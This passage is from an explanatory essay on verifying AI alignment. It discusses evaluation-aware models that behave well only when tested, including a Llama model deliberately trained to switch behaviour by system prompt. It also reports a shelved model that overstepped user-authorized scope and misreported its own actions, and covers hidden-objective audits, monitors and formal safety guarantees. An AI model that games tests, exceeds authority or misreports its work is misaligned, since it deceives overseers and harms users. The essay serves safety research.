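| What the verifier assumes | In favour of treatment 1 | In favour of treatment 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Right goal, accurate beliefs, everyone moved to group 1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The same, but each probability distribution in the AI's beliefs may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| Accurate beliefs, but a goal that counts at least 90% of true recoveries | −0.64 | −0.82 |
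| Right goal and accurate beliefs, but only the new share of patients in group 1 (90%) is known | −0.55 | −1 |
| Accurate beliefs, but a goal with no known relation to the right one | −1 | −1 |

### Changes that nobody can describe

In the example with the second drug, the verifier knew exactly what was about to change. Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 3 covers the case in which the agent learns that something has changed but not how. For example, a hospital might tell its AI that patients at a new site differ in blood pressure without saying how they differ. Bellot and colleagues prove that such an agent is never weakly predictable. The smallest gap is −1 for every pair of decisions, regardless of the record's contents or length.

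The agent must fill in the missing details itself, and its record doesn't show how it will do so. It may assume that the new patients respond to the treatments as the old ones did, or that they respond in the opposite way.

Several kinds of added knowledge improve the bounds. Data from the new site help if the agent receives them too. In the fourth row of the table, the hospital has told the AI that 90% of the new patients are in group 1, compared with 40% before, and the first bound rises from −1 to −0.55. That formula isn't exact, so the AI may be more predictable than this bound suggests. Watching the agent in several environments, each with a different condition held fixed, also narrows the range, because each environment excludes some of the world models that fitted the others. The bounds also become strictly tighter if verifiers can show that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure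 and recovery after accounting for some third measurement.

Moving the cheese and watching the mouse gives the most useful knowledge. This increases the missing quantity, P(z), which is the share of past cases in which the new condition held. The theorems therefore support the same advice as the CoinRun experiments.

Even then, behaviour can't settle some questions about motives. Bellot and colleagues say an agent intends to be fair if it would expect the same result for a person had that person belonged to another group. Behaviour only narrows the expected difference to a range of width 1. If 70% of patients in one group recover with a treatment, the agent may believe that anywhere from 0% to 100% of the same patients would have recovered had they belonged to the other group. The range always includes zero, so behaviour can never prove that the agent intends to be unfair. The range is also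 too wide to show that the agent is even close to fair by this standard.

### Systems that recognize tests

The verifier has so far assumed that an agent behaves the same way whether or not it is observed. A system with evaluation awareness breaks this assumption. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) formalises this by letting an agent's policy depend on a signal Z as well as on its history of observations and actions. Z carries some information about whether the agent is being tested, and might be a phrase in the instructions, unusually tidy data or a familiar style of question.

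Two possible agents are what Santos-Grueiro calls normatively indistinguishable under a test if they produce the same results with the same probabilities on everything the test can record, even though one is aligned and the other isn't. Theorem 1 makes three assumptions:

1. The test covers a finite set of histories.
2. The possible agents include some whose behaviour depends on Z.
3. Two different agents exist that behave identically on the histories in the test and differently on others.

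It concludes that no test of this kind can tell those two agents apart.

The proof depends almost entirely on the third assumption, because two agents that behave identically throughout the test must get identical results. It does not use the second assumption. A corner-seeking mouse and a cheese-seeking mouse satisfy the theorem in mazes with the cheese in the corner, although neither knows what a test is. Santos-Grueiro rightly describes the result as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. Like Friedl and colleagues' lemma about training, it identifies an agent that developers haven't excluded, but does not establish whether they should expect to encounter it.

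Evaluation awareness still makes the problem worse, in a way the proof doesn't show. Adding a maze with the cheese elsewhere exposes an ordinary proxy goal, but an agent that recognizes tests could pass in every maze and still act differently in the same mazes after testing ends.

Santos-Grueiro simulated a mild form of this. An agent has to cross a grid to a goal without stepping in lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails always line the bridge, but in use they are present only half the time. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another wants to save steps and takes a risky shortcut whenever it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 simulated runs in each setting, they failed at these rates:

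| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are missing | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The shortcut-taking agent did slightly better in the tests. An accuracy bound from those runs could have certified a failure rate below 0.02%. This was true of the test layouts, but the failure rate in use was more than 2,000 times that bound. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that relies on the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. That would be a capability failure, which the tests also can't distinguish from the wrong goal.

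### A model built to switch

To show that a language model can have such a policy, Santos-Grueiro trained one, starting from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The training examples paired the same user prompts with two system prompts (the instructions that a developer puts before a conversation). The correct output was a label meaning "refuse" if the system prompt indicated an evaluation, and a label meaning "comply" if it indicated normal use. Training took a few hundred steps on a single ordinary graphics card. The model then gave the intended label every time on new user prompts with the original system prompts.

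Rewording the system prompts greatly changed the result. Over 2,880 cases with paraphrased instructions, the model gave the intended label in 15.9% and neither label in two-thirds. In the 1,440 cases where the paraphrase meant "normal use", the model chose "comply" once and "refuse" 501 times.

The model had therefore learned to react to particular wording and had little grasp of whether it was being tested. It is a poor example of a system that understands its situation, but it shows how testing with variations can fail. A tester who didn't know the original wording could have described normal use in many different ways and almost never seen the second policy.

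The experiment is an existence proof, as Santos-Grueiro says. The model switched because it was trained to, so its perfect score can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces such behaviour. To estimate that, evaluators would have to take models that were not trained to switch and compare their behaviour in situations that differ only in how much they resemble a test.

### How different behaviour can be

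Tests still have value when an agent is evaluation-aware, because it can behave differently in real use only as far as it can tell real use from a test. Santos-Grueiro derives from this that, if tests and real use are equally common, the probability of any action differs between them by at most √(2I), where I is the information, in nats, that the agent's observations carry about which of the two it is in.

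A simpler argument gives a limit in terms of guessing. Suppose the best possible guesser, with access to everything the agent observes, identifies the setting correctly with probability a. Someone could also guess from the agent's behaviour, by answering "real use" whenever the agent misbehaves and "test" whenever it doesn't. This guess can't beat the best one, and working out its accuracy gives

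misbehaviour in use ≤ misbehaviour in tests + (2a − 1).

Suppose layouts in the lava world differ only in whether they have guardrails. The best guess is then "test" when guardrails are present and "real use" when they are missing. This guess is right 75% of the time, so the failure rate can be at most 50 percentage points higher in real use than in testing. The shortcut-taking agent's failure rate was 48 points higher, close to that limit. The √(2I) formula gives a looser limit of about 66 points for the same example.

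The argument is attractive because it makes no assumption about the agent's goal, but it requires an upper limit on a, which is difficult to get. Asking a model whether it is in a test gives only a lower limit, because the model may notice more than it reports. Training a classifier to separate test transcripts from real ones also gives only a lower limit, because a better classifier may exist. A model may also respond to tests without ever mentioning them in its written reasoning.

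Even if the best guesser is right only 55% of the time, the agent may still misbehave in 10% of real cases after never misbehaving in tests. To guarantee a rate below one in 1,000, testers would have to reduce the guesser's accuracy to 50.05%. The most promising way to do this is to build tests from recorded real tasks, which brings them close to the exchangeable cases that conformal prediction needs. This may be practical for everyday work, but there are few real records of the dangerous opportunities that worry people most, such as a chance to disable a safeguard, and convincing imitations are hard to make.

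Santos-Grueiro concludes that to go further, verifiers need information beyond a system's inputs and outputs, such as evidence from its internal workings.

### A model that failed its alignment tests

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

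Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, described the model as better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at completing hard tasks without human help. But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stays within the scope its users have authorized and one of whether it truthfully reports what it has done. Zeff adds that it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

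A company that looked only at how many tasks the model completed would have released it. A model that ignores the limits of its authority may even complete more tasks, since it never stops to ask. OpenAI could see the problem because it scored alignment separately, as Mikulik proposed when he put capability and alignment on two axes.

The failures are stronger evidence than a pass would have been. One false report refutes the claim that a model always describes its actions honestly, while a clean record only limits our estimate of how often it doesn't. Evaluation awareness mostly makes this imbalance worse, because a model that behaves better when it notices a test looks safer than it is. It can also have the opposite effect if a model behaves worse because it believes nothing in the test is real.

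The standard was also partly relative to the model's predecessor. Holding back a model that does worse than its predecessor is sensible, but a model that only matches its predecessor may still misreport its actions just as often.

The two results also don't show what goal a model has. A model may misreport its work because it has learned to seek the appearance of success, as Redwood Research suspects of current models, or because it lost track of what it did during a long task. OpenAI didn't need to know the cause when it decided against release, but its researchers would need to know it to decide what to change in training the next model.

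## Evidence from inside the model

A network's weights and input together determine the probability of each action it can take. So if two networks with the same design would behave differently in any situation, their weights must differ. Behavioural tests can't distinguish the cheese-seeking mouse from the corner-seeking mouse while the cheese stays in the corner, even though the two have different weights. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues doesn't rule out using this difference, because it covers only training strategies that depend on the agent's behaviour. Access to the weights helps only if someone can work out from them what the system would do in untested situations.

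### What an inspector would have to show

Suppose each mouse scores every possible move as

a × (progress towards the cheese) + b × (progress towards the corner)

and takes the move with the highest score. When the cheese is in the corner, the two kinds of progress are equal, so only the sum a + b matters. A mouse with a = 1 and b = 0 then behaves exactly like one with a = 0 and b = 1. An inspector who could read a and b would know which mouse was which without moving any cheese.

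A real network has weights, which stay fixed after training, and activations, which are the numbers its units produce as they process a particular input. Unlike a and b, these aren't labelled. The inspector would have to find a pattern of activations that stands for the cheese's position, then show by experiment that the mouse steers by it. One such experiment is to alter the pattern so that it indicates another square and see whether the mouse changes course. A missing pattern can also be informative, because an agent can't steer towards something it doesn't represent. Trinh and colleagues concluded that their CoinRun agent's internal representation seemed to leave out the coin.

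A guarantee built on such evidence could state that the mechanism choosing the mouse's moves computes a route to the cheese in every maze from a stated set. Or it could state that no mechanism in the network would ever make the mouse pursue something else. The second claim is much harder to establish because the inspector has to account for the whole network, while finding a and b requires understanding only part of it. For example, the formula above might have a third term that is zero in every maze anyone has examined but sends the mouse to the exit when the floor is green. The first claim also fails in any maze where this term determines the mouse's moves, so a partial account gives evidence about the goal without guaranteeing it. AI Forge's request for ways to trace how agents form goals is a request for this kind of partial evidence.

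### Estimating rare behaviour from structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to calculate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic, without having to read the model's goals. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, from 2025, starts with a detector that labels each output 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The rate to estimate is the average label over some distribution of inputs. Testers could run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophic outputs, but by the 3/n rule they would need three million runs with no catastrophic output to show that the rate is below one in a million.

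Knowing the network's structure can greatly reduce the number of runs needed to estimate the probability of a rare output. Suppose the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the network shows that the three are independent. If each holds once in a million runs, the probability that all three hold is 10^−18. Estimating the three rates separately takes about three million runs, while observing the combination directly takes about 10^18. This shortcut depends entirely on the conditions being independent, and showing that they are requires an understanding of the network. ARC imagines this understanding as an explanation in a formal language that an algorithm, rather than a person, would use to compute the estimate. The explanation might be as long as the network itself and just as unreadable.

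Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made a first attempt at this estimation on small models with one, two and four layers. They estimated how often a particular token, a word or piece of a word, would be the model's top choice for what comes next when the inputs were random strings of a given type, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. They picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and got the true figures by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. The estimation methods were limited to about 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would almost always miss the token.

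One of their methods, quadratic logit decomposition, works like this:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs. For each, record the 512 activations just before the final step, which converts them into a score for every token.
2. Rescale the activations so that different directions are uncorrelated and equally spread out.
3. Find the direction in which the shortest move away from the average makes the target token the top choice.
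4. Split every recorded activation into the part along that direction and the remainder.
5. Combine each part from one run with the remainder from every other run. This gives 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial activations. The estimate is the share of them that would produce the target token.

Sorting the parts lets a computer count the successes without building every combination. The method can give a positive estimate even if none of the 65,536 inputs produced the token. If the two parts contribute equally to the token, estimating an event with probability p takes about 1/√p runs instead of 1/p. For a one-in-100-million event, that is 10,000 runs instead of 100 million. The method saves no runs if only one part affects the token.

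Step 5 is the weak point because it treats the two parts as independent. Step 2 makes them uncorrelated, but the remainder could still be unusually large whenever the first part is far from average in either direction, and the artificial activations would not reproduce that pattern. Extra runs improved the method only up to a point, which Wu and Hilton attribute to the independence assumption.

They scored each estimate q against the true probability p with

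loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high, and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The table gives the average losses over eight types of input.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess, standing in for sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Better of two search methods | 1.37 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

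The structural method beats sampling, but its loss is still 2.16, the same as for an estimate 23 times too high. Its lead is also smaller on the larger models.

The search methods look for inputs that produce the token, then correct the estimate because the search makes such inputs overrepresented. They did better here, but they depend on finding such inputs. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. It is infeasible to find an input that leads to a chosen output, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. For alignment, they are concerned about a model that looks for clues that it is being tested and behaves well only when it finds them. They suggest choosing a distribution wide enough to give at least a tiny probability to any input the model could meet in use, and estimating the rate of catastrophe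 over that distribution.

### Which way the estimates err

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that the scores above came after an adjustment fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Without the adjustment, the search methods often estimate a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens, and quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, especially for those tokens.

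Their own method reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations, discards those furthest from producing the target token, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random within the region that meets the current threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats. If half the population survives each stage, an event that takes 20 stages has a probability of about one in a million. On the same small models, this method was less biased than quadratic logit decomposition. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did clearly better on the one-layer and four-layer models and about the same on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate.

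The second result matters more for a safety guarantee because underestimates are the dangerous error. But a tendency to overestimate does not guarantee an upper bound, and the newer method still made some severe underestimates. Parulekar and Liu attribute these to a mismatch between the real activations and the distribution they had assumed.

### Networks that nobody has to run

ARC's strongest result so far is an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running the network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies it to multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, with normally distributed inputs. The algorithm describes the input distribution by its cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the means and covariances and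 continues with measures of how far the distribution departs from a normal one. It then approximates the cumulants of each layer's activations from those of the layer before, starting from the inputs and continuing to the output.

In networks with two hidden layers, the best versions of Wu and colleagues' method had around 1,000 times less squared error than sampling for the same amount of computing. With four hidden layers they had 10 to 100 times less, and with eight they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. Wu and colleagues prove that their method has the advantage in sufficiently wide networks of any fixed depth, at least for a mathematically convenient class of networks.

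The advantage is greatest for rare events. With enough computing power for 5,695 sampled runs, sampling does worse than guessing zero when an event is rarer than one in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error stayed under 30% for events 100 times rarer, about one in 570,000.

However, these networks have random weights and so have learned nothing and have no goals. The experiment therefore tests the arithmetic but does not address the hard part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the method worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because training makes the weights less random and the estimates are reliable only for random weights.

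### From random weights to learned ones

ARC's plan for trained networks rests on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. The conjecture is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does in the same time. The algorithm must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC illustrates with an example but has not formally defined. Suppose a simple analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, and the algorithm then checks 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets a 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic algorithm would put it at 100/2^n, because it has found no reason for the other inputs to give the same output.

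The approach is attractive for dealing with evaluation awareness because it does not extrapolate from an agent's good behavior in tests to other situations unless the explanation gives a reason to.

The method also requires finding the explanation, which ARC would build up during training by recording each piece of structure as the weights acquire it. If this took as much computation as training, it would double the total, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding catastrophe. Developers could then train the model to lower its estimated rate of catastrophe. This would make the estimate a training target, so it would have to stay accurate under the same optimization pressure that makes reward models unreliable.

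A serious objection is that any explanation of limited length has to leave things out, and the natural rule is to keep whatever accounts for the network's good performance. That rule could miss the switch in a system that seeks the cheese until training ends and then goes to the corner, because seeking the cheese fully explains its training score. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* argues that a method would have to explain such scheming reliably, although it contributes nothing to performance, without also explaining countless other irrelevant details, and sees no way to do this. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that it now has much clearer and bolder answers to most of these questions.

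Clearer answers have not yet led to working methods. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to get from learned structure to better estimates, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". It also says that ARC has spent little time defining what counts as a good or catastrophic outcome, without which there is nothing to estimate.

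### Auditing a model with a planted goal

Auditors ask whether people can discover a finished model's objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) built a model whose objective they knew. They first taught it about errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had only been told about, so it had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly.

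Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how it had been trained. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find it. The successful teams' techniques included searching the training data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can often interpret.

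This experiment is the best direct evidence that access beyond behaviour helps, but it doesn't isolate what the weights contributed, because the three teams that had the weights also had the training data. A team could find documents about reward-model errors by searching that data, without looking at any activations. Also, only one team had neither the weights nor the data.

The sample is also small. If a team with full access finds the objective with probability d, three successes out of three have probability d³. Setting this to 0.05 gives d ≈ 0.37, so the result supports, with 95% confidence, only a detection rate above 37%, and only for this model. Suppose operators think there is a 10% chance that their own system has a hidden goal, and auditors never raise a false alarm. A clean audit would then lower the 10% to about 6.5% if the detection rate is 37%, to 2.7% if it is 75%, and to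 about 0.1% if it is 99%.

To use a measured detection rate in that calculation, researchers would have to plant many different goals in many models and count how often auditors find them. The rate would still apply only to planted goals. A goal that researchers instil on purpose, using documents written to teach it, may be tidier and easier to recognize than one a model picks up by accident.

### Monitors in use

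Anthropic's researchers also look inside the company's own models during alignment evaluations and after incidents. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey says that Anthropic's investigations of its models' unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which features of the situation led to its decision. Behaviour alone did not settle these questions in the cybersecurity incidents, where a wrong goal and a mistaken belief could lead to the same action.

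Reading a model's written reasoning used to be a partial substitute for examining its internals, but Lindsey reports that this method is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's interpretability team therefore now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. For years its main aim was a full account of how networks work, broken down into understandable parts, but that has proved difficult. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them on its deployed models. According to Lindsey, though, they are not yet reliable enough to serve as a primary line of defense.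 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's interpretability team.

Both decisions look sensible for catching misbehaviour now, but they are a setback for guarantees. Showing that no mechanism in a model triggers another goal requires a complete account of the model, which both teams have stopped treating as their main aim.

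One of the translation tools, which Anthropic calls a natural language autoencoder, is a version of Claude trained to turn Claude's activations into readable text. Because this tool is itself a learned system, its users need reason to believe that its text describes what is in the activations, and not only what its training rewarded. Friedl and colleagues describe the same difficulty with evaluators. Anthropic can measure how often a monitor catches known cases of misbehaviour, but that is a reliability guarantee about the monitor, and it may not extend to a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded yet.

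Inspection can still improve ordinary tests. If researchers find the activations that a model produces when it treats a situation as a test, they can suppress them and see whether its behaviour gets worse. Worse behaviour would be strong evidence that earlier tests had made the model look too safe. Unchanged behaviour would be weaker evidence that those tests were accurate, because the model might also recognize tests by some other signal the researchers missed. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* cites Anthropic's interpretability work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a major influence.

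### When there is nothing legible to find

Auditing works only if the network represents its goal in a form somebody could recognize, and it may not. A mouse that ends up in the corner only through habit has no representation of the corner in its activations, and an inspector looking for one would correctly report that there was none. If Redwood Research is right that current models act on a jumble of motivations and bad habits, this could be common. ARC's approach is better suited to such cases, since an estimate of how often a system causes harm doesn't depend on whether the harm comes from a goal or from habits.

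Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Cryptographic results indicate that, under widely accepted assumptions, someone can plant behaviour in a network that no practical method will find, even with full access to the weights. These results limit what inspection can guarantee for every network, but they are only weak evidence about a typical one, because nobody is deliberately hiding behaviour during ordinary training. ARC again proposes monitoring training, and recording each structure before anything can disguise it. The developer can do this, but a buyer who receives only the finished weights cannot.

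## Guarantees on outcomes, whatever the system's goal

Several research groups hope to prove that certain harms from AI systems won't happen, without proving anything about the systems' goals. Similarly, if no path in a maze leads to a trap, no mouse will fall into it, whatever the mouse is looking for. AI Forge's request for provable limits on agents is one example of this approach.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the general form of such a guarantee. It has three parts:

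- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

In the maze, the world model is a map, the specification is "the mouse never enters the trap", and the verifier is a program that traces every route from the start. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the mouse learned its policy or whether anyone understands its network.

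Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read). Only levels 8 to 10 count as strong guarantees, and even extensive automated testing ranks below level 8.

### Translating a program

One of their examples is a language model that translates software from C, an old programming language prone to memory errors, into Rust, which prevents many of them. In an invented case, the model translates a C function that averages two whole numbers and drops any fraction.

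1. The world model states what inputs the function can receive and what an attacker can do. Here, each input is between 0 and one billion.
2. The specification requires the Rust function to return the same number as the C function for every permitted pair of inputs, and to be free of a listed set of security flaws.
3. The language model writes the Rust function and a proof, and the verifier checks the proof. The main step is that two permitted inputs add up to at most two billion. A standard 32-bit integer can hold that sum, so both functions halve the same number.

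There are about 10^18 permitted input pairs. A language model whose goal was to sabotage the software could make the Rust function return a wrong answer for one secret pair, and random tests would almost never find it. But the two functions would then not be equivalent, so no valid proof of equivalence would exist.

The proof may be far too long for anyone to read. People only have to trust the program that checks it, which Dalrymple and colleagues say can be a few hundred lines long. An untrusted system can therefore write both the code and the proof.

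### How the goal comes back in

The proof shows only that the translated function meets its specification. If the C function should have rounded to the nearest whole number but didn't, the Rust function repeats the mistake. The Rust function could send its inputs to a stranger while returning the right averages, unless the specification forbids it. The proof also depends on the world model's assumptions about inputs. If another program supplies 1.5 billion twice, the sum overflows and the proof doesn't apply.

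Engineers can probably specify all of this for an averaging function. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that Goodhart's law applies to easily measured substitutes for harm, and that even unlimited data on human judgements may fit more than one reward function.

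One advantage of a safety specification over a goal is that it can be much less complete. It can require the mouse to stay out of the trap without mentioning cheese. But a mouse that meets this specification may never look for the cheese, so the guarantee limits harm without making the system do what its operators want.

The world model is a more serious problem. Suppose the map leaves out a hole that leads through a wall to the trap. A mouse running to the corner will probably never find it, but a clever mouse that is looking for a way to the trap will. Whether the omission matters therefore depends on the mouse's goal and ability, which the guarantee was supposed to make irrelevant.

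Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The bound ε must also hold for every step the system might choose, including those it chooses because the model is wrong about them.

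People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do, without predicting which, and requiring the system to be safe in every case. A self-driving car, for example, would have to be safe whether or not a pedestrian steps into the road. This removes the need for a detailed theory of how pedestrians behave, but if the range is too wide, no moving car can be proved safe.

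### Proofs about software and proofs about the world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world are out of reach in the near term. Formal verification deduces properties from fully stated rules, and no complete set of rules is available for physics, chemistry or biology.

Dickson's main example is the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs in the code wouldn't make the software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

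The problem is worse in biology. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would verify, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a stated limit. Dickson replies that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* estimates that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

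Even a correct proof is about a design, so a buyer must still check that the actual machine matches it. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to do this.

A commenter on Dickson's post objects that it attacks a stronger proposal than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Their paper contains both the stronger proposal, which Dickson criticizes, and the narrower one the commenter defends, which is to build DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The narrower guarantee doesn't require simulating a body and looks achievable, but it covers only the pathogens somebody has listed.

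Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit. Both points are sound, but they support careful estimates better than strong proofs, and Dickson does not object to rough estimates.

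They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated harmful plans reliably, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because the system has to predict the course of one plan, while the verifier has to cover every plan the system might try. An accurate model encoded in a network's weights is also little use to a verifier that can't interpret it.

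Their best argument for world models is that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. When a system's world is simpler than the system itself, proving something about the effects of its actions should be easier than understanding its network. The averaging function also meets this condition, but an assistant probably doesn't, because its world includes its users.

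Another option is to replace the network with code that can be proved correct. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk in favour of provable safety, describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into ordinary code, and researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. Once the code replaces the network, anything else the network might have done no longer matters. The speaker calls this a toy example, and nobody knows how to write most of what a language model does as code that short.

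### A British programme turns to software

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple directs. The programme's original plan had two main parts: a mathematical toolkit for controlling physical systems, and specialized AI systems that would use the toolkit.

By late November 2025, ARIA had dropped the next phase of the second strand. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), it cancelled the selection of a dedicated machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. General-purpose models had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the team would have developed seemed likely to arrive soon without it. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no applicant.

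ARIA instead broadened the toolkit to include software and hardware verification, auditable multi-agent systems, and less formal kinds of knowledge. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose parts once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. A decade earlier, a DARPA program showed that formally verified software could be made meaningfully secure, and AI may make such software faster and cheaper to produce.

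ARIA also hopes that AI companies will train models on the toolkit. A model would succeed only if it proved its code correct for all cases, which leaves much less room for cheating than a set of tests. This training would not expose the model to engineers' mistakes, though an error in the specification could still mislead it.

ARIA says that it still believes in the original vision and that it chose the new applications because results are needed sooner. But the programme has moved towards the kinds of systems for which Dickson agrees that proofs work. *Formal Verification is Overrated* also welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. For example, a firewall can provably block every connection that its rules forbid, but an AI system with permission to use a connection can still send harmful commands through it.

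### A cautious bound on the probability of harm

Nobody can write down a world model for most of what a general agent does, so a system must learn one from data. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask how to bound the risk of an action when several theories of the world fit the data.

They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can go wrong if the right member is in the minority. Listening only to the most worried member is safe, but an implausible theory could block every action. The remedy is to weight each theory by its posterior probability, which combines how plausible it was before the data (its prior) with how well it predicted the data.

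The strongest version of the bound ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest risk that any of these theories gives. With invented numbers and α = 0.01:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Risk of harm it predicts | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | Yes |
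| B | 8% | 1% | Yes |
| C | 1.5% | 30% | Yes |
| D | 0.5% | 90% | No |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is about 1.1%, but the bound is 30%. If operators refuse any action whose bound is above 5%, they will refuse this one.

The theorem requires α to be smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory. Under that condition, with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's true risk ever exceeds the bound. Unlike conformal prediction, the theorem doesn't require exchangeable cases, so the data may come from changing circumstances. It also makes no assumption about the goal of the agent that proposes the actions.

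This approach handles ambiguity well. Suppose one theory says harm occurs when someone gets hurt, and another says it occurs when a sensor records an injury. They make the same predictions while the sensor works, so the data can't distinguish them, just as the training mazes couldn't distinguish the cheese from the corner. The bound uses whichever theory predicts more harm, so it doesn't depend on knowing which is right. If the first theory also treats tampering with the sensor as harm, the operators can refuse an action that would disable it. They have to prevent the first such action, because the false records that follow would count as evidence against the right theory.

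However, caution can greatly reduce an agent's reward. Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a game with ten levers, where pulling a lever caused an explosion if the reward was too high. The game had 1,024 possible settings, all equally likely at first, so the theorem gives no guarantee unless α is below 1/1,024. With α close to zero, the agent was allowed almost no actions and received little reward. With α close to one, explosions were frequent. In between, the method did about as well as averaging the theories, and sometimes worse.

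The theorem also requires the true theory to be on the list. This is easy to arrange for ten levers but not for the real world, and Bengio and colleagues include it among their open problems. Another open problem is that a neural network would have to estimate the probabilities, and the agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

### Scientist AI

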